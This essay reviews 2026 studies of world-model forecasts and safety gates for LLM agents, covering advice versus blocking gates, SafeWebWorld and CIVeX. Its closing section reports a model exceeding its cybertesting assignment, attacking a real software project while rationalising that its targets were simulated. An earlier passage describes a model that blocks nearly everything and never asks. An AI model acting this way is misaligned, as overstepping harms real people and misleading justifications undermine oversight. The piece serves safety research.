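In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested nine vision-language models on four tasks that involved acting in an environment. Each model could first try an action in an exact copy of the environment, so the predicted outcomes contained no errors. In one task, FrozenLake, the agent had to cross a grid without falling. It could test a doubtful move in the copy, see whether it fell, and choose again.

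Most of the models did worse on average with the simulator than when they weren't told about it; the GPT-5 models were the exceptions. Some agents used it in fewer than 1% of cases, and agents misused the simulated results about 15% of the time. Some simulated only one course of action, so they had nothing to compare it with. Others relied on their own confident reasoning instead of the simulated results. Requiring agents to simulate didn't reliably help.

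Larger GPT models consulted the simulator less often than smaller ones. Llama models consulted it most and gained little. Qian and colleagues measured task success, not harm, and all nine models are well behind the best of late 2026. Even so, the experiment separates the ability to predict consequences from the ability to use predictions, which LeCun treats as one in his argument. Most of these agents could not make better choices even with access to almost perfect predictions.

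### Predictions as advice and as a gate

A designer can also take the choice away from the agent and block any action with a bad forecast. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared three arrangements:

- With no prediction, the agent simply acts.
- With prediction as advice, the agent may ask a world model what a proposed action would lead to, and then decides for itself.
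- With prediction as a gate, the world model checks each eligible action before it runs. If the forecast is too risky, the gate blocks the action and sends the agent an explanation, and the agent proposes something else, which the gate checks again.

Suppose an agent is about to publish a report that still contains people's names, which the rules forbid. Without predictions, it may not notice the problem. If predictions are only advice, it may request one, receive a warning and publish anyway. The gate would block the draft and allow a corrected version, provided that the forecasts were right.

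Zhao and colleagues tested four language models as agents. In the main experiment, each model also served as its own world model. One environment, HarnessAudit, has agents do digital office work under rules about tools, files and the flow of information. Its safety score falls when an agent breaks those rules, and another score measures how much of the task the agent completes. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

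| Agent | Safety: none | Safety: advice | Safety: gate | Completion: none | Completion: advice | Completion: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

The gate raised the safety score of every agent, though GLM and GPT-5.6-Terra completed noticeably less of their work. Advice had no consistent effect. Differences of about two points probably mean little, since Qwen scored 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8 in three sets of runs without predictions. The drop in Qwen's score with advice is more convincing because it recurred with two other world models, at 4.8 and 5.9 points. With those world models, the gate raised Qwen's score by only 3.7 and 2.7 points, compared with 8.3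 when Qwen made its own predictions.

The records give some idea of why advice failed. Agents consulted the world model at least once in 25% to 47% of office tasks. They changed their next action after about 90% of consultations, but the recorded rate of unsafe actions corrected to safe ones was between 0% and 20%. Some agents also treated a favourable forecast as permission. In one case, an agent asked for a forecast before filing an official report because it couldn't take the report back. The world model found no violation, the agent filed the report, and the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule.

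In the other environment, IS-Bench, which simulates household tasks, the gate had mixed results. The share of tasks that an agent completed with every safety check confirmed rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini, fell from 28.3% to 21.2% for GLM, and changed by less than two percentage points for the other two. This share was low for all four agents. Without predictions, GPT-5.6-Terra completed 97.5% of its tasks, but only 27.5% with every safety check confirmed.

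GPT-5.6-Terra is an accidental control in the household results, because it never consulted the world model in the advice setting. Its rate of confirmed safe success was still 5.5 points lower than without the tool, at 22.0%. Forecasts cannot have caused this drop, so it must have come from either chance or the tool's presence in the instructions. Only larger changes, such as Gemini's gain, therefore deserve much weight.

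The gate also raised the average number of tokens per office task from about 135,000 to 850,000, or 6.3 times as many, and multiplied the number in household tasks by 3.2. Most of an agent's actions are harmless, but the gate has to check many of them to find the few that aren't.

### Forecasts more than one step ahead

A gate is most valuable when an action looks harmless now but causes damage later. Zhao and colleagues found that forecasts were weakest in these cases. They showed seven models the beginning of a recorded session and a proposed action, and asked whether that action or a specific later one would break a safety rule. The forecasts went up to six actions ahead in office work and three in household tasks.

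Overall accuracy made the models look better at detecting risks than they were. Suppose 10 of 100 actions are risky, and a model correctly flags three of them and nothing else. It is right about 93 actions but misses 70% of the risks. Several of the tested models showed a somewhat similar gap beyond the first step, where their accuracy remained fairly stable but the share of risks they caught fell sharply. They also became worse at naming the rule the agent would break.

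This test is harder than predicting an action's consequences because, to judge the third action in a session, a model must also predict the agent's second and third actions. The researchers compared its answer with what the agent actually did, so some of the errors reflect uncertainty about the agent rather than a poor understanding of the environment. A planner that chooses its own later actions, like the robot planners that simulate several steps ahead, doesn't face that difficulty in the same form. Special training may also help, because Qwen-AgentWorld detected a comparatively stable share of risks at longer range when it judged the later step directly.

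### Why corrupted forecasts still improved safety

Zhao and colleagues then altered the forecasts before the gate and the agent received them. Four of the five alterations damaged the explanation, deleted it, or replaced it with filler or unrelated text. When unrelated text replaced the explanation, Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, but its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. Several of these alterations also raised GLM's safety score and lowered its completion score. Gemini scored worse on both measures.

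The researchers conclude that agents don't faithfully use the content of the forecasts. For the explanations, this seems right for Qwen and GLM. But all four alterations left the judgement of whether the action was risky unchanged, so the gate could still stop an action on the basis of the original forecast, even if the agent received nonsense as the reason. The result therefore shows that much of the safety gain came from stopping actions rather than from explaining the danger, but not that a gate works equally well with bad predictions. The explanation mattered more for getting the work done, since an agent told only that its report is unacceptable may not realise that it should remove the names.

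The fifth alteration reversed the judgement, so that the gate blocked actions with safe forecasts and allowed those with dangerous ones. The table shows the safety score followed by the completion score. It also includes a version that replaced the forecast with the result of running the action in a separate copy of the environment.

| What controls the gate | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
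|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Ordinary forecast | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Reversed forecast | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Trial run in a copy | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

The reversed gate produced the highest safety scores in the table. If a world model flags 10 of 100 proposed actions as risky, the ordinary gate blocks those 10 and the reversed gate blocks the other 90, which leaves the agent few chances to break rules. Gemini's perfect safety score came with less than 5% of the completion credit, so a safety score alone can't distinguish accurate prediction of risks from blocking most actions.

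Some of the ordinary gate's benefit may also come from blocking actions regardless of their risk. Zhao and colleagues don't report a control that blocks the same number of actions at random, which would help test this. The completion scores provide indirect evidence. Qwen's safety score rose 8.3 points while its completion score fell only 1.2, which would be surprising if the gate blocked actions indiscriminately. GLM's completion score fell 8.4 points, so its safety gain is harder to interpret.

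The trial runs raised Gemini's safety score ten points above its score with ordinary forecasts, and Gemini completed slightly more work. The other two agents were about as safe as before. A trial run shows only the immediate result of one action, and an agent can follow a safe step with an unsafe one.

A correct forecast can lose its effect over several steps. In one household simulation, an agent proposed pouring water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the world model recommended switching off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulator had no way to do this. The agent then proposed pouring again. The danger had not changed, but the new forecast, which mentioned the live strip, rated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, on the grounds that careful pouring could manage it. The gate allowed the action, and the agent failed the safety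 check.

### Plausible forecasts that omit the deciding fact

The second forecast about the kettle at least included the hazard, but other forecasts omit it. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (Hu, Cristea and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is about to install a software update from an unverified source. A world model predicts that the update will install successfully. This is probably true, but the prediction omits that the source is unverified, which should stop the agent. That fact is already on the web page and isn't a consequence of installing the update, so a model that has learned to describe the next screen is unlikely to repeat it.

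Hu and colleagues built a benchmark, SafeWebWorld, to test whether forecasts contain the information needed for a safety decision. Each case includes a user's goal, a security policy, a web page and a proposed action. The model must predict the action's result, identify the decisive evidence and decide how to respond. It should execute the action if the policy permits it, ask if authority or intent needs clarifying, and block the action if the policy forbids it. The unsafe cases include unauthorised payments, requests for passwords and pages with hidden instructions to the agent.

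People judged 86.1% of 3,000 predictions from ten open models to be plausible. Their decisions were much less satisfactory. One model, WebSynthesis-Qwen3-8B, was strongly biased toward blocking. It allowed only 0.08% of unsafe actions, but it never asked in any of the cases that called for asking. This model would look excellent on a test that counted only dangerous approvals, as the reversed gate did.

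Training on security examples didn't reliably solve the problem. It could make a model much better at reporting the decisive evidence but worse at choosing when to ask or block. To find out why, Hu and colleagues examined the scores each model gave to the three responses. Adjusting how those scores were turned into a final choice, without retraining the model, recovered a substantial part of the lost performance, though how much varied between models. The scores therefore partly distinguished asking from blocking, but this distinction was lost when they were turned into a choice. The adjusted models still did poorly on closely matched cases that required different responses, so they couldn't reliably determine who may authorise what.

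An agent that cannot ask its mentor about doubtful actions can only block or execute them. If it blocks them all, people will be tempted to switch the safeguard off. If it executes them, the mentor has no chance to prevent the harm.

### Checking whether the data can reveal the effect

Even a forecast that mentions every relevant fact can be wrong about what an action will do. Some of Qwen-AgentWorld's training data came from public recordings of people's terminal sessions. Suppose administrators delete a directory only after a colleague has told them that nobody uses it. The recording shows a harmless deletion but not the conversation. An agent that deletes directories without asking anyone would get different results.

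Rovai (2026), in *CIVeX*, proposes a check for this problem. Before a language-model agent changes anything, a program consults a causal graph that people have supplied, and asks whether the existing data can reveal the action's effect. The effect is

θ = E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)],

where T says whether the agent takes the action and Y measures how good the result is. The program then returns one of four verdicts:

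- It executes the action if the data identify the effect, even a cautious estimate of the benefit is at least zero, and the cost is acceptable.
- It rejects the action if the cautious estimate is negative or the cost too high.
- It calls for an experiment if the data can't identify the effect, but the action is cheap and reversible.
- It abstains if the data can't identify the effect and an experiment would be too costly or impossible to undo.

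In Rovai's worked example, an agent proposes adding an index to a database table to make queries faster. Engineers may have added indexes mostly to tables with many queries and few writes, which differ from other tables even without an index. The graph shows that the numbers of queries and writes influence both the decision to add an index and the result, so the program adjusts for them. It estimates a saving of 3.10 milliseconds, with a lower limit of 2.85, and approves the index. If the graph also showed an unrecorded factor that influenced both, the estimate would be unreliable, and the program would call for an experiment or abstain.

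If the graph is correct and the statistical assumptions hold, the chance that CIVeX approves an action whose average effect is harmful is at most α, which is 5% in the example. This limit is useful for a database index but weak for an irreversible action. It also applies only to the average effect, so a command that saved 3 milliseconds nearly every time but very rarely destroyed the table could pass if Y measured only speed.

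Rovai tested CIVeX on 1,890 artificial cases of operations such as restarting a service or changing a database. In 840 of them, a strong hidden factor made harmful actions look beneficial and beneficial ones look harmful. CIVeX approved no harmful actions in any of the 1,890 cases. It correctly approved beneficial actions in 39.4% of the 840 cases, compared with 54.5% for a program given the true effects. A rival gate that did not use the graph approved harmful actions in 28.3% of the 840 cases.

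Claude Opus 4.7 was given the same graph and a summary of the data, and was told to reason step by step. It also approved no harmful action in the strongly confounded cases it judged, but it approved beneficial actions only about half as often as CIVeX. In the milder cases, it made a harmful choice 0.2% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made harmful choices in both groups, at rates of 1.0% and 2.3%. A capable language model can thus do much of this reasoning, but a fixed calculation applies the rule every time.

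The test favoured CIVeX. In the strongly confounded cases, all its useful approvals depended on experiments, and the benchmark supplied the results of a perfect randomised trial without any damage. A real agent would have to carry out the action to get those results, and 45.5% of the actions in that group were harmful. CIVeX therefore doesn't solve the problem of exploring safely, and it relies on someone else to specify which actions the agent can undo.

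The program also relied on the graphs to identify hidden factors. When Rovai tested errors in the graph, he removed observed factors but told the program that an unrecorded influence existed. The program became more cautious, and its correct approvals fell from 32.4% to 17.9%. A hidden factor missing from the graph would be more dangerous, because the program would accept the misleading data and confidently give its approval.

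### Foreseeing harm and acting anyway

All these safeguards assume that an agent which foresees harm will try to avoid it. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found evidence against that assumption while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond its assignment in nine of 43 runs, and that its actions affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In the most serious case, the model tried to attack a real software project unrelated to the test. AISI says the incident caused no real-world harm.

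*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) examined the causes of this behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) used simulated versions of the original test and found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

During the task itself, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It may have failed to apply something that it could state when asked, or it may have reached a convenient conclusion because it was pursuing the task. Either way, predicting the attack's effects on the software more accurately would probably not have been enough, because the model's error was about whether the people affected were real. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies,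 though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

A gate outside the agent can reject the agent's justification for an action. But when the same model supplies the forecasts, as in the main experiment with predictive gates, it may repeat the mistake and predict that no real person will be harmed. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could also make agents harder to monitor, because a reader may take them for an honest misunderstanding. AISI has responded by strengthening the isolation and monitoring of its tests rather than relying on the model's foresight, on the principle that the environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.
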